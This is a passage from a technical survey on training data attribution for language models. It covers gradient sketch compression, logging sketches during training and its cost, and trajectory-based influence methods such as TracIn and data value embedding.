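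*Regime Change* (2011) found a similar trade-off in signal processing, when reconstructing a signal from random measurements with a fixed total number of bits. The best precision was about 7 bits per measurement for a clean signal and about 2 bits for a noisy one.

*QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) stored randomly projected gradients at one bit per value to choose fine-tuning data. This reduced the store for about 270,000 examples from 16.54 GB to 1.03 GB. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the top-scoring 5 percent of the data, averaged 65.9 percent on three benchmarks with the one-bit store and 66.2 percent with the 16-bit store. But a random 5 percent of the data averaged 64.7 percent, so even a much worse store could have lowered the average only slightly on this test.

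One-bit storage works better for some kinds of sketch than others. Heo and colleagues compared the scores from one-bit and 16-bit versions of the same sketches on GPT-2. The correlation was about 0.9 for EOGP and 0.82 for LoRIF. For LoGra with random matrices, it was 0.60 at 12 KB per example and only 0.09 at 96 KB. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-preconditioning makes the coordinates more equal in size, so replacing their magnitudes with a common scale introduces less error.

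### Retraining GPT-2

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and gave each compression method between 12 KB and 1,536 KB per training example. They computed the LDS from 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. EOGP with 96 KB had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients, which take over 400 times as much space.

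They also removed the 50 to 300 examples that each method ranked as most influential for a group of 50 test passages, then retrained the model with five random seeds. Removing EOGP's top-ranked examples raised perplexity on those passages more than removing the other compression methods' top-ranked examples did.

### OLMo 2, and a substitute for retraining

The larger tests used fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Retraining these models hundreds of times was infeasible, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely each method reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 training examples for 100 queries. They used the Spearman correlation over the whole ranking and NDCG@20, which measures how many of EK-FAC's top 20 examples appear in the method's top 20, with more weight on those near the top.

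EOGP matched EK-FAC's rankings about as well with less than 16 KB per example as the other compression methods did with over 100 times as much storage. In an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, PCA worked better than keeping EK-FAC's steepest directions, and one-bit storage worked better than half precision with the same amount of storage.

Agreement with EK-FAC is a reasonable substitute for retraining, at least on GPT-2. Across 28 GPT-2 configurations, LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with NDCG@20 and 0.84 with the Spearman measure. Nobody has checked whether this relationship holds at 32 billion parameters.

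The comparison could also favour EOGP, because EOGP uses EK-FAC's curvature. Heo and colleagues therefore gave LoGra and GraSS the same half-preconditioning on the 7-billion-parameter model, and EOGP still did substantially better. The small candidate pool is a bigger concern for pretraining, because selecting the top 20 of 1,000 examples, or 2 percent, is far coarser than selecting the top 20 of 3.7 billion sequences.

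### Storage and build time

These are the resources needed with 2,048 coordinates per layer. The times are for one B200 GPU and documents of about 500 tokens, and they exclude the time spent fitting the curvature.

| OLMo 2 model | Full gradient (GB) | EOGP sketch (KB) | EOGP seconds per example | LoGra seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 | 28.9 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 7B | 13.0 | 57.8 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
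| 13B | 25.4 | 72.2 | 0.147 | 0.166 |
| 32B | 62.4 | 115.6 | 0.247 | 0.278 |

Each layer takes 258 bytes per example, 256 for the signs and 2 for the scale. At the 7-billion-parameter model's storage per example, sketches for 3.7 billion sequences would fill about 214 TB.

All examples share the same PCA matrices, which take about 1 GB per layer for the 32-billion-parameter model, or 481 GB for all 448 layers. That would add about 4 percent to a store of 100 million examples, but it would be far larger than a store of 100,000. Reducing k to 256 cuts the total to 60 GB. Fitting the matrices takes 18 minutes once the first-step coordinates are on disk.

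### Keeping a few layers instead

A simpler way to shrink a gradient is to keep it for only some of the model's weight matrices. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared this with random projection on a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. They had another model paraphrase each example, then tested whether the paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's gradient than to those of four similarly worded examples. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

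The full gradient found the right example 99.3 percent of the time. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the weight matrix that most improved accuracy, reached 99.8 percent with less than 5 percent of the parameters. In a harder version, where the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, the full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8 percent, while the best subset reached about 36 percent. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities better but did not perform better on the task.

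The result doesn't show that selection is better for a gradient store. The greedy search needs a task to optimise, and a developer who doesn't know the later queries has no such task. Finding the source of a paraphrase also doesn't test whether removing that source would change the model. The vectors were also large. One percent of this model's gradient is still 12 million numbers, about 50 times as many as EOGP keeps for the smallest OLMo 2 model with 2,048 coordinates per layer. Selection took about 4 GPU hours and projection took more than 900, but Hinterleitner and colleagues used TRAK's projection code, which is far slower than a two-sided projection.

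Schioppa found that using only some layers substantially distorts influence scores compared with the full gradient, and advised against it. *LESSER* (2026) reports that gradients from the output layer alone often work as well as full gradients for choosing post-training data, but notes that attribution may need information from many layers. When the later queries are unknown, compressing every layer is therefore safer than dropping most of them.

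### Choosing the directions before training

Inline logging needs a basis (the set of directions to keep) before it can store the first gradient, but Heo and colleagues fit EOGP's basis to a finished model. Their implementation is also hard to run inside a training job because its first step produces 235 MB of coordinates per example for the 32-billion-parameter model, which would be 240 GB for a batch of 1,024 sequences. They write these coordinates to disk and apply the PCA matrices later, one layer at a time.

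**A random basis** avoids the problem. *Traceprop* already logs random sketches during fine-tuning and applies the curvature when a query arrives. In its test of LoGra's software on a small transformer, random matrices had a slightly higher LDS than PCA matrices (0.639 versus 0.629). A random basis had drawbacks in the GPT-2 results, where LoGra needed far more storage than EOGP and its random sketches performed poorly with one-bit storage.

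A developer could also log long random sketches during training, then shorten them with PCA afterward. This is an inference from how LoRIF finds its main directions in stored sketches, and nobody has tested it as a substitute for EOGP. The developer would need temporary storage for the long sketches, and PCA could not recover anything the random projection had lost.

There is only indirect evidence for using **a basis from an earlier checkpoint**. *ALinFiK* (2025) tracked the gradients of 500 examples through the training of the Pythia models. The cosine similarity between an example's gradients at consecutive checkpoints was near 0 at first but near 1 by step 50,000 of 143,000, and it rose sooner in larger models. However, small changes between checkpoints can still add up to a large change by the end of training.

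Studies of memory-saving optimisers, which also project gradients onto a few directions, give a less encouraging picture:

- Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ori*, measured the overlap between the main gradient directions ten steps apart in a 60-million-parameter model. It was only 0.55 to 0.75, where 1 means identical. Some of the difference may come from comparing different batches.
- *Q-GaLore* (2024) found that the main directions settled early in some layers of a 130-million-parameter model but kept changing until the end of training in others.
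- *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) also found differences between layers over 50 steps of fine-tuning Llama-3-8B.

None of these studies measured influence scores, and EOGP may be less sensitive to drift because it keeps many more directions than most of them tracked. One could test this directly by fitting EOGP to an early checkpoint, using that basis to compress gradients from the final model, and measuring how much the LDS falls. Fitting the basis early is most promising for fine-tuning, where the pretrained model already exists and may change relatively little.

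**A basis from a smaller model** would not fit the large model's gradients, because the two models' layers have different dimensions. A basis from a separately trained model of the same size would probably not help either, because that model's internal features would be arranged differently. The smaller model could instead replace the large one for the whole analysis, but *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-the-shelf smaller models are suboptimal substitutes when choosing fine-tuning data.

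**Refitting the basis at intervals** would follow the model as it changes. Luo and colleagues found that their optimiser performed worse when it updated its directions less often. But an optimiser can discard each gradient after using it, while a gradient store must keep old sketches comparable with new ones. The developer would therefore have to save every basis and project each query through all of them. Ten sets of PCA matrices for the 32-billion-parameter model would take 4.8 TB, which is small beside the 116 TB of sketches for a billion examples. A harder problem is that each basis would preserve a different share of the query gradient. Examples from one part of training could then rank higher just because their basis preserved more of it. This is again an inference, and it should be tested before anyone relies on rankings that span several bases.

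## How are sketches captured inside a running training job, and what does it cost?

A random projection doesn't depend on the finished model, so a developer can start storing sketches at the first training step. The training code needs only hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes its forward or backward pass. A hook can copy a layer's inputs or gradients without changing how the model trains.

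### One instrumented step

*Traceprop* logs a batch in five stages:

1. During the forward pass, a hook on each tracked linear layer keeps the input activations a for every token.
2. During the backward pass, a second hook keeps the output gradients g, which are still separate for each example.
3. The GPU multiplies each a and each g by a small random matrix and builds the example's sketch from the results, as in LoGra.
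4. The GPU updates two running sums for the layer, one of the projected activations' outer products with themselves and one of the projected output gradients'.
5. The sketch waits in a buffer on the GPU. The tool copies the sketches and the sums to ordinary memory once, at the end of the run.

In the earlier two-token example, the activations projected to 3 and −2, and the output gradients projected to −0.5 and 1.5, which gave a sketch of −4.5. The running sum for activations grows by 3² + (−2)² = 13, and the one for output gradients grows by (−0.5)² + 1.5² = 2.5. If each random matrix has k rows, each sum is a k × k matrix.

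These sums are K-FAC's two factors, computed in the projected space, so the developer doesn't need a second pass over the data to estimate the curvature. When a query arrives, the software multiplies every sketch by the inverse square roots of the two damped matrices, and inner products between the results are K-FAC influence scores. But because training uses the real next tokens as labels, the sums are empirical Fisher statistics. With 64 rows each, the two matrices have 8,192 entries per layer, so saving a copy with every checkpoint would take little space.

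The raw vectors take much more memory than the sketches. One 4,096-token sequence produces about 210 MB of half-precision activations and output gradients at Apertus's feed-forward layer. Training normally frees this memory as soon as the backward pass finishes with the layer, but Traceprop holds the vectors until the end of the step, which is fine for the small layers it tracks. For full-size layers, projecting inside the backward hook, as Liu and colleagues do in dattri-LLM, is safer because the raw vectors never accumulate.

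In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) also compress gradients inside the backward pass, but with a projection called TensorSketch. It adds the entries of a, with random signs, into m slots, does the same with g, and combines the two lists by convolution. This gives the same result as adding every entry of the full outer product, with random signs, into m slots. The variance of the estimates falls as 1/m, while a two-sided projection's can fall only as 1/√m. However, TensorSketch needs a Fourier transform for every token. For a GPT-2 model with 135 million parameters, Kaissis and colleagues estimate that the sketches take about one-thousandth as much memory as full per-example gradients.

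### What gets in the way

Pretraining code often packs several documents into one sequence. If the two tokens in the example above came from different documents, the hook should store their products, −1.5 and −3, separately instead of adding them to get −4.5. This works only if the model can't attend from one document to another. Otherwise, part of the second document's loss flows back through the first document's tokens, so those tokens' output gradients mix both documents' losses. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026), a method for choosing pretraining documents during training, masks attention between documents, so summing over a document's tokens gives its exact gradient. Without the mask, a single backward pass can't separate anything smaller than the packed sequence.

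Large runs also split each batch into micro-batches and add up their gradients before updating the model. The parameters don't change in between, so Liu and colleagues can merge the sketches into one record for the step. But if training averages the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch, a document's gradient shrinks when the document shares a micro-batch with longer ones. The developer has to save each micro-batch's divisor to correct the scale.

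Another memory-saving technique, activation checkpointing, discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. A naive hook would count the recomputed layers twice. dattri-LLM detects the repeated forward pass and matches it to the right backward pass.

Clipping happens after the hooks have run, so the sketches describe the unclipped gradients. If the batch's total gradient has length 4 and the limit is 1, training divides the gradient by 4, but the sketches are not scaled down. Saving the divisor at each step is enough to correct for this.

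Adam is harder to account for because it rescales every parameter's gradient separately, using averages from earlier steps. A random projection mixes the parameters together, which makes this rescaling impossible afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale each gradient before storing it, and keep a random subset of its entries instead of a projection. The rescaling has to happen during training, while Adam's averages for each step still exist.

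Capturing sketches takes more work when a model doesn't fit on one GPU. In fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU stores a slice of every weight matrix and fetches the other slices when it computes a layer. Each GPU still runs its own examples through complete layers, so its hooks receive complete activations and output gradients. In dattri-LLM, each GPU writes its own files, and the software merges their indexes when someone reads the store. The largest training runs may also divide individual layers among GPUs, so that each GPU receives only part of a layer's inputs. Because projection is linear, each GPU could project its part and the results could be added, but this requires extra communication. Liu and colleagues describe support for FSDP and for ordinary data parallelism, where every GPU has a full copy of the model.

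Some layers leave no separate gradient for each example. Batch normalisation, common in image models, rescales each example using averages over the whole batch, so one example's loss depends on the others. *Traceprop* warns against using its per-example method on such models. Transformers usually avoid this problem because they use layer normalisation, which treats each token separately. Mixture-of-experts models can still have it if their loss includes a term that balances the experts' workload across the batch.

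Each sketch also needs a label that connects it to its text. dattri-LLM uses a hash of the example's content, which stays the same however training shuffles the data. It also records the training step to distinguish repeated appearances of the same text. It writes each record before adding it to the index, so a crash leaves the earlier part of the store readable.

### Measured overhead

*Traceprop*, published in September 2026, has the most careful timings of logging during training. The timings come from fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. Each run lasted 200 steps on one A100 GPU, with batches of eight sequences of 128 tokens. The table shows how much each tool added to training time.

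| Model | Traceprop | LogIX, random matrices | LogIX, PCA matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 32-bit, 10 repeats | 2.6% | 10.7% | 147.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 16-bit, 5 repeats | 11.3% | 27.0% | – |

On a small test model, Traceprop and LogIX with random matrices were about equally accurate. The PCA version was very slow, mainly because it needs a separate pass to find its directions before logging can start.

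About two thirds of Traceprop's overhead on the smaller model came from the curvature sums, even though they involve very little arithmetic. The likely reason is the fixed time it takes to start each of many small GPU operations. Profiling on the larger model supports this: each step's logging took about 45 milliseconds of CPU time but only 14 milliseconds of GPU time. Grouping layers of the same shape made the logging code 1.42 times faster but reduced total overhead only from 11.3 to 11.1 percent. *Traceprop* does not explain why overhead grew between the two models. The two runs also used different numerical precision, which makes it hard to read their overhead figures as a trend.

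A simpler version logs gradients from only the model's last block and doesn't use curvature. It stores 512 numbers, or 2 KB, per example. On four models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it added 0.30 to 1.08 percent to training time. It projects that block's whole gradient with a single dense matrix, which would take up tens of gigabytes if it covered every layer of a 1-billion-parameter model.

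### Why pretraining could cost more or less

Each timing run processed only about 205,000 tokens, while a single early batch of Apertus's training had 4.2 million. The sketches were also small, with 8 × 8 numbers per layer, compared with 64 × 64 in LoGra's large test. The tracked layers were small LoRA matrices, whereas pretraining would need hooks on layers with thousands of inputs and outputs. For models without LoRA, Traceprop's general-purpose logger records only the average gradient of each batch, so it would need further work to log individual pretraining examples.

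Other differences could make pretraining's overhead lower. The fixed time needed to start each GPU operation matters less when the operation handles thousands of tokens. Ordinary LoRA steps also need unusually little compute because they skip the weight gradients of the frozen layers, so any added work is a larger percentage of the step. Sketches of size 64 × 64 should add about 1 percent to a large layer's arithmetic, but data movement and communication between GPUs will probably determine the actual overhead. In one small check, training GPT-2 on two GPUs with last-block logging had a measured overhead of 0.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percent, which provides little evidence about either factor.

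The difference would matter for a large budget. For every $1 million spent on training compute, an overhead of 2.6 percent costs $26,000 and one of 11.3 percent costs $113,000.

Methods that score examples during training and then discard the gradients provide better evidence about full-parameter training. Fan and Jaggi pretrained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens each. On every fourth step, hooks compared each document's gradient with a target gradient computed from examples of what the model should learn. They estimated that this added about 5.6 percent more arithmetic.

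Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated each example's contribution at every training step while keeping about 95 percent of normal training speed (*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*). Their method processed 87.9 examples per second, compared with 25.6 for a version that built each example's full gradient. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that computing its simpler scores hardly slowed pretraining of a small GPT-2 model, while computing scores that included curvature roughly doubled the training time.

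*OPUS* (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, using the gradients of sequences to choose which ones to train on. It can compress each layer's gradient to 8,192 numbers, but most of its runs did not use compression. To save time, it scored each sequence using only 512 of its tokens.

Hooks can run throughout pretraining, at least for small models, and their overhead can be a few percent. But these methods need a target before training starts, and they don't write billions of sketches to disk. *Traceprop*, *Bergson* and Liu and colleagues give no example of a frontier developer or open-model project that kept gradient sketches throughout pretraining, though a developer could have done so without announcing it.

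### Choosing a capture tool

LogIX can wrap any backward pass, including one that belongs to training. Its documentation shows a few lines of code that log each batch's gradients and covariance to disk. Its integration with Hugging Face, a popular library for training language models, instead replaces the training command with one that extracts gradients from an existing model.

Another problem with using LogIX during training is that, by default, it freezes all parameters outside the layers it tracks. This saves time in a separate pass but would stop those parameters from learning during training. *Traceprop* had to unfreeze them to make a fair comparison. LogIX's documentation lists FSDP, which shards models, as supported, but Liu and colleagues report that it isn't.

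Bergson, a tool from the research group EleutherAI, can collect gradients during or after training. For ordinary training, it adds a callback to Hugging Face's trainer that saves projected gradients and, optionally, the step at which each example appeared. The September 2025 notes in EleutherAI's *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution* report an overhead of about 17 percent but don't specify the model or hardware.

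Bergson's June 2026 paper focuses on stores built from a single checkpoint. Bergson also provides a separate trainer for MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run. Its developers have not tested it on models larger than 7 billion parameters. For very large pretraining runs, they suggest training with a faster library and using Bergson only for the backward phase.

dattri-LLM, released in September 2026, is the easiest to attach to existing code. The developer wraps the whole training call, and the hooks work out for themselves when each step has finished. Liu and colleagues used it with the unmodified trainer for the OLMo models to capture gradients while all 7 billion parameters of OLMo-3-7B were learning. That run had only 16 steps, so it shows that the method works on a full model but not what it costs over months.

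Liu and colleagues say the capture adds almost no overhead, but they don't time it separately. Their closest measurement is from a fine-tuning job that dropped the least useful half of every batch. Steps took 146 milliseconds instead of 89, or 64 percent longer. The extra time includes computing a target gradient, scoring the batch and removing the dropped examples' gradients from the update. Logging alone should add less time, since it needs none of those steps.

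Their main speed test measured attribution on finished models. It scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens on four H200 GPUs. These are the results for K-FAC, in sequences per second, including Kronfluence, an older library for K-FAC and EK-FAC:

| Qwen model | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 375 | 61 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| 3B | 120 | 31.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 7B | 92.2 | 32.6 | 0.8 | – |
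| 32B | 16.8 | 9.7 | – | – |
| 110B | 5.9 | – | – | – |

A dash means the library ran out of memory. The comparison with LogIX is the fairest because dattri-LLM and LogIX both used 64 × 64 projections, while Bergson and Kronfluence computed curvature for uncompressed gradients. Bergson also handled the 110-billion-parameter model for plain gradient inner products, at 4.9 sequences per second compared with dattri-LLM's 6.9. dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative across all methods and model sizes.

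The 110-billion-parameter result shows that hooks and sharding can work together at that size, but it isn't evidence that anyone has logged a training run that large, which would also need memory for the optimiser and the gradients of all the weights.

### A storage budget

The hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens has about 3.7 billion sequences. The size of the gradient store depends almost entirely on the size of each sketch:

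| Sketch for each sequence | Size | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 numbers from the last block | 2 KB | 7.5 TB |
| A small one-bit EOGP sketch | 16 KB | 60 TB |
| EOGP with 2,048 bits per layer, for a 32B model | 116 KB | 420 TB |
| LoGra at 64 × 64, for a model with 200 linear layers | 1.6 MB | 6,000 TB |

The EOGP rows show how much space such sketches would take up if a developer could choose their directions before training. Random directions are available from the start, but sketches that use them would probably be less accurate for the same space.

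A 16 KB sketch takes up about as much space as the text it describes. The 60 TB store takes up as much space as about 625 full checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, each holding the weights and Adam's two averages in 32-bit precision. At the disk price implied by Choe and colleagues' LoGra test, the 60 TB store would cost about $15,000 a year to keep and the 420 TB store about $105,000. Both are modest sums for an organisation that can afford the training run. Petabytes of LoGra sketches would be harder to justify and slow to search.

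Writing the smaller sketches to disk shouldn't be a bottleneck. A batch of 1,024 sequences produces 16 MB of 16 KB sketches, spread over all the GPUs in the run. But the sketches can't stay in the buffer until the end of training, as they do in Traceprop, so the GPUs would have to send them to disk regularly while they continue computing.

Storing a separate sketch for each document packed into a sequence would increase the total from 60 TB to 240 TB if sequences held four documents on average. The budget also includes each sequence only once, so a run that repeats its data and logs every appearance needs proportionally more space.

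### Logging only a sample

A developer can reduce both storage and overhead by logging only some of the examples. A 1 percent sample of the hypothetical run has 37 million sequences, and even 116 KB sketches of them would fit in 4.2 TB.

Such a sample works well for broad causes but badly for rare ones. If 1,000 documents taught the model a behaviour, the sample would include about ten of them, and the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 23,000. If only ten documents were responsible, the chance of missing them all would be 90 percent. Averages over a whole website or topic would still be useful. If the sample included ten of the 1,000 sequences in the earlier example, each with a cosine of 0.02 with the query, the noise in their average score would be about 0.005, a quarter of the signal.

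The developer should choose documents by a fixed rule, such as a hash of the text, so that anyone can later work out which documents the sample covers. The developer could also log every document from sources that seem risky and sample the rest, then adjust for the different sampling rates when comparing totals.

Logging only some steps also reduces the slowdown. If the hooks slow a step by 11.3 percent, running them on every tenth step adds 1.1 percent overall. In a run that sees each sequence once, the sequences in skipped steps are never sketched, so the logged steps need to be spread evenly across the run, especially if the mix of data changes. When training repeats its data, the developer can instead log different examples on each pass until every example has at least one sketch.

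Dropping layers distorts the scores, as Schioppa found, so a developer short of space would do better to log fewer examples.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to avoid this compromise. The OLMo-3-7B set that Li and colleagues analysed has 2.2 million examples. At 116 KB per sketch, storing sketches of all of them would take about 255 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

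## Do gradients logged mid-training measure influence on the final model?

A logged sketch describes how an example was changing the model at one point in training. Later training can weaken, redirect or cancel that effect, so a mid-training sketch doesn't by itself measure influence on the final model. A gradient computed after training instead describes how the finished model would change if it were trained on the example once more.

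### How later steps change an effect

In a model with one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the effect of leaving an example out of one step shrinks by 10 percent at each later step. If leaving the example out shifts the parameter by 1, the gradient of the other examples at the next step changes by 1 (the curvature times the shift), so that step undoes 0.1 of the shift and leaves 0.9. By the end of training, 35 percent of a shift made 10 steps earlier remains, and 0.5 percent of one made 50 steps earlier.

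If the curvature were 0.01, 95 percent of the effect would remain after 50 steps. In a model with one parameter of each kind, a shift of (1, 1) would become about (0.005, 0.95), which is smaller and points in a different direction.

The influence function averages over when an example appears in training. If our one-parameter model saw the same example at every step of a long run and got the same gradient each time, the surviving effects would add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 times that gradient. This equals the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence function. Wang and colleagues' work on trajectory-specific leave-one-out derives the general result that the influence function approximates an example's average effect over all the steps at which it could have appeared. The derivation assumes that the parameters, curvature and learning rate stay the same throughout training,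 which they almost never do.

### TracIn adds up credit along the way

TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, traces how the query's loss changes each time training uses an example. If a step uses only one example, that example caused any change in the query's loss during the step. Adding up these changes gives each example's total credit, and the credits of all the examples add up to the query's total drop in loss. For batches, TracIn estimates each example's share from gradients:

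TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the steps t that used example z.

On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

Both gradients come from the same step, so the query must exist during training. A practical version, TracInCP, recomputes both gradients at a few saved checkpoints. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a tenth of the training labels were wrong. TracInCP ranked the images by each image's influence on its own loss, and the top fifth contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels. The top fifth as ranked by influence functions contained less than half of them.

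TracIn doesn't account for how later steps change an example's effect. Suppose 51 identical examples, one per step, move a model's only parameter, θ, from 0 towards 1, and the query's loss is ½(1 − θ)². The loss starts at 0.5, and TracIn credits the first example with reducing it by 0.1. But skipping that example would raise the final loss by only 0.0000025, because the other 50 would move θ almost as far.

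*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* defends this way of giving credit because deleting one of many near-copies changes almost nothing, even if the copies together matter a lot. That is a good reason to use TracIn to divide credit, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the final model would be different without a particular document.

### Following one example to the end

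A year before TracIn, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out how to follow an example's effect through the rest of training. The derivation compares the original run with one that leaves example z out of step s:

1. Step s would have moved the parameters by −ηₛ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) because of z. Without z, they end the step shifted by δ = ηₛ∇ℓ(θₛ, z).
2. At each later step t, both runs use the same batch but start from slightly different parameters. The batch gradients therefore differ by about Hₜδ, where Hₜ is the curvature of the batch's loss. The step changes the shift from δ to δ − ηₜHₜδ, or (I − ηₜHₜ)δ.
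3. After the last step, the inner product of the shift with the query gradient gives the change in the query's loss.

Writing Jₜ for I − ηₜHₜ, the result is

ℓ(θ′_T, q) − ℓ(θ_T, q) ≈ ηₛ · ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)ᵀ · J_(T−1) ⋯ Jₛ₊₂ Jₛ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(θₛ, z).

This is the unrolled influence formula, which estimates trajectory-specific leave-one-out. In the one-parameter example, every J is 0.9. The training gradient comes from the step that used the training example, and the query gradient comes from the finished model, so the query can be chosen after training.

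The second step of the derivation treats the gradient as a linear function of the parameters, and the resulting errors can build up. For neural networks, Hara and colleagues could only prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps, but they assume that the curvature falls during training and that longer runs use smaller learning rates, so that the rates add up to roughly the same total for a run of any length.

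Hara and colleagues save each step's batch, learning rate and full set of parameters. For each query, they start with its gradient and work backwards through the run, multiplying by one J at a time and comparing the result with the training gradients at each step. This is practical for small models. For Apertus, saving 16 GB of parameters at each of 2.6 million steps would take about 42 petabytes, and every new query would require going back through the run again. Other ways to handle the long product are exact differentiation through training and SOURCE, which divides the run into segments.

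### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues go backward through training once for all queries. The query gradient is the only part of the unrolled formula that isn't known when training ends, so they compute the rest for each training example and call it the example's data value embedding. The example's influence score for a query is then the inner product of this embedding with the query gradient.

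The method also needs the curvature at every step. Wang and colleagues approximate it with the batch's empirical Fisher matrix, which is computed directly from the logged gradients, so they don't need to save the parameters at every step.

The full procedure is:

1. During training, log a sketch g of each example's gradient, using a two-sided random projection. Record the step and its learning rate.
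2. After training, start at the last step with a matrix M full of zeros.
3. For each example in the step's batch, compute the embedding e = η(g − Mg).
4. Add egᵀ to M for every example in the batch, then move back one step and repeat from step 3.

Suppose a one-parameter model trains for three steps on one example each, with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients of 2, 1 and 2. The last example's embedding is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and M becomes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The middle example's embedding is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.06, and M becomes 0.4 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.46. The first example's embedding is 0.1 × (2 − 0.46 × 2) = 0.108. The first and last examples have the same gradient, but the first has only about half as much effect on the final model.

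M contains the part of an early example's effect that later training will remove. In a model with many parameters, later training removes the most from examples whose gradients resemble those of later examples. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence when many similar documents follow than when few do. When an example is repeated in training, its embeddings from each appearance are summed.

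M stays manageable because the method treats each layer separately. With sketches of 1,024 numbers per layer, each layer's matrix has about a million entries. The recurrence must run through the steps in order, but the developer can divide the run into segments, process them in parallel and join the results. Dividing the run also gives each example's influence on the checkpoints between segments.

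Wang and colleagues compared the method's computing requirements with LoGra's on Pythia-410M, trained on 1 percent of the Pile, a large public text collection. Both methods used one A100 GPU and 1,024 numbers per layer.

| | LoGra | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak GPU memory while preparing the store | 63.6 GB | 64.6 GB during training, 0.84 GB afterwards |
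| Examples prepared per second | 41.6 | 667.5 |
| Peak GPU memory when answering queries | 16.3 GB | 16.3 GB |
| Examples scored per second | 640 | 640 |

Preparation is sixteen times faster with the backward recurrence than with LoGra because the recurrence only reads sketches logged during training, whereas LoGra needs a second gradient pass over all the data using the finished model. This comparison excludes any slowdown from logging the sketches. Wang and colleagues reduce that slowdown by copying sketches off the GPU and writing them to disk while training continues.

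### The test on handwritten digits

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked 100 images at random and repeated the training without each one in turn, keeping the batches in the same order. They removed the image only from the last pass through the data in one version of the test, and from every pass in the other.

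For a network of fully connected layers, the embeddings' scores had a high rank correlation with the actual changes in both versions, after both 3 and 10 passes, while the influence function's scores had almost no correlation with them. For a small convolutional network trained for 10 passes, the embeddings' scores had correlations of 0.818 when the image was missing from the last pass and 0.682 when it was missing from all of them.

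This is good evidence that the recurrence works under favourable conditions. The fully connected networks used uncompressed gradients, and all the networks in this test used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so the test doesn't show how well the method works with compressed sketches or with the optimisers that language models use. In a separate check on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues compared scores from shorter sketches with those from sketches of 4,096 numbers per layer. Data value embedding agreed with its own longer-sketch scores better than LoGra did, but this agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

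### Three phases of influence

With embeddings for a whole run, Wang and colleagues could plot how much each batch influenced the final Pythia-410M model. They found three phases:

- **A short, high-influence start.** Gradients are very large during roughly the first 2,000 steps and then shrink quickly, so later training doesn't fully erase these early effects.
- **A long, low-influence stretch.** Gradients are now similar in size from step to step, and examples lose influence as later ones teach the model similar things.
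- **A gradual rise.** Examples closer to the end have fewer later steps to weaken their effects.

Wang and colleagues divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, which rose from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and fell again towards the end. Dividing by a small rate makes a batch look more influential than it was, so these curves overstate the influence of batches in the first and last phases.

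In a separate experiment that supports the general pattern, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M while choosing examples whose gradients matched those of held-out text. Choosing examples this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96 percent of the benefit of doing so throughout training. Choosing them only at the start, for less than 4 percent of the run, gave about half the benefit.

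The phases also appeared in GPT-2 trained from scratch, but not always when training continued from an existing model. When a pretrained GPT-2 was trained further on the Pile, influence did not rise at the end of training. It did rise on WikiText-103, perhaps because three passes through this smaller dataset led to overfitting.

Partway through training, even an exact copy of the query can have low influence. Wang and colleagues queried a GPT-2 model with a passage from its training data about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential example was a different passage, about the history of a war. The video game passage ranked first only after the second and third epochs.

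### Correcting for AdamW

The formulas so far assume SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) found that this mismatch causes large errors.

For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. If the batch gradient is g, it updates them as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

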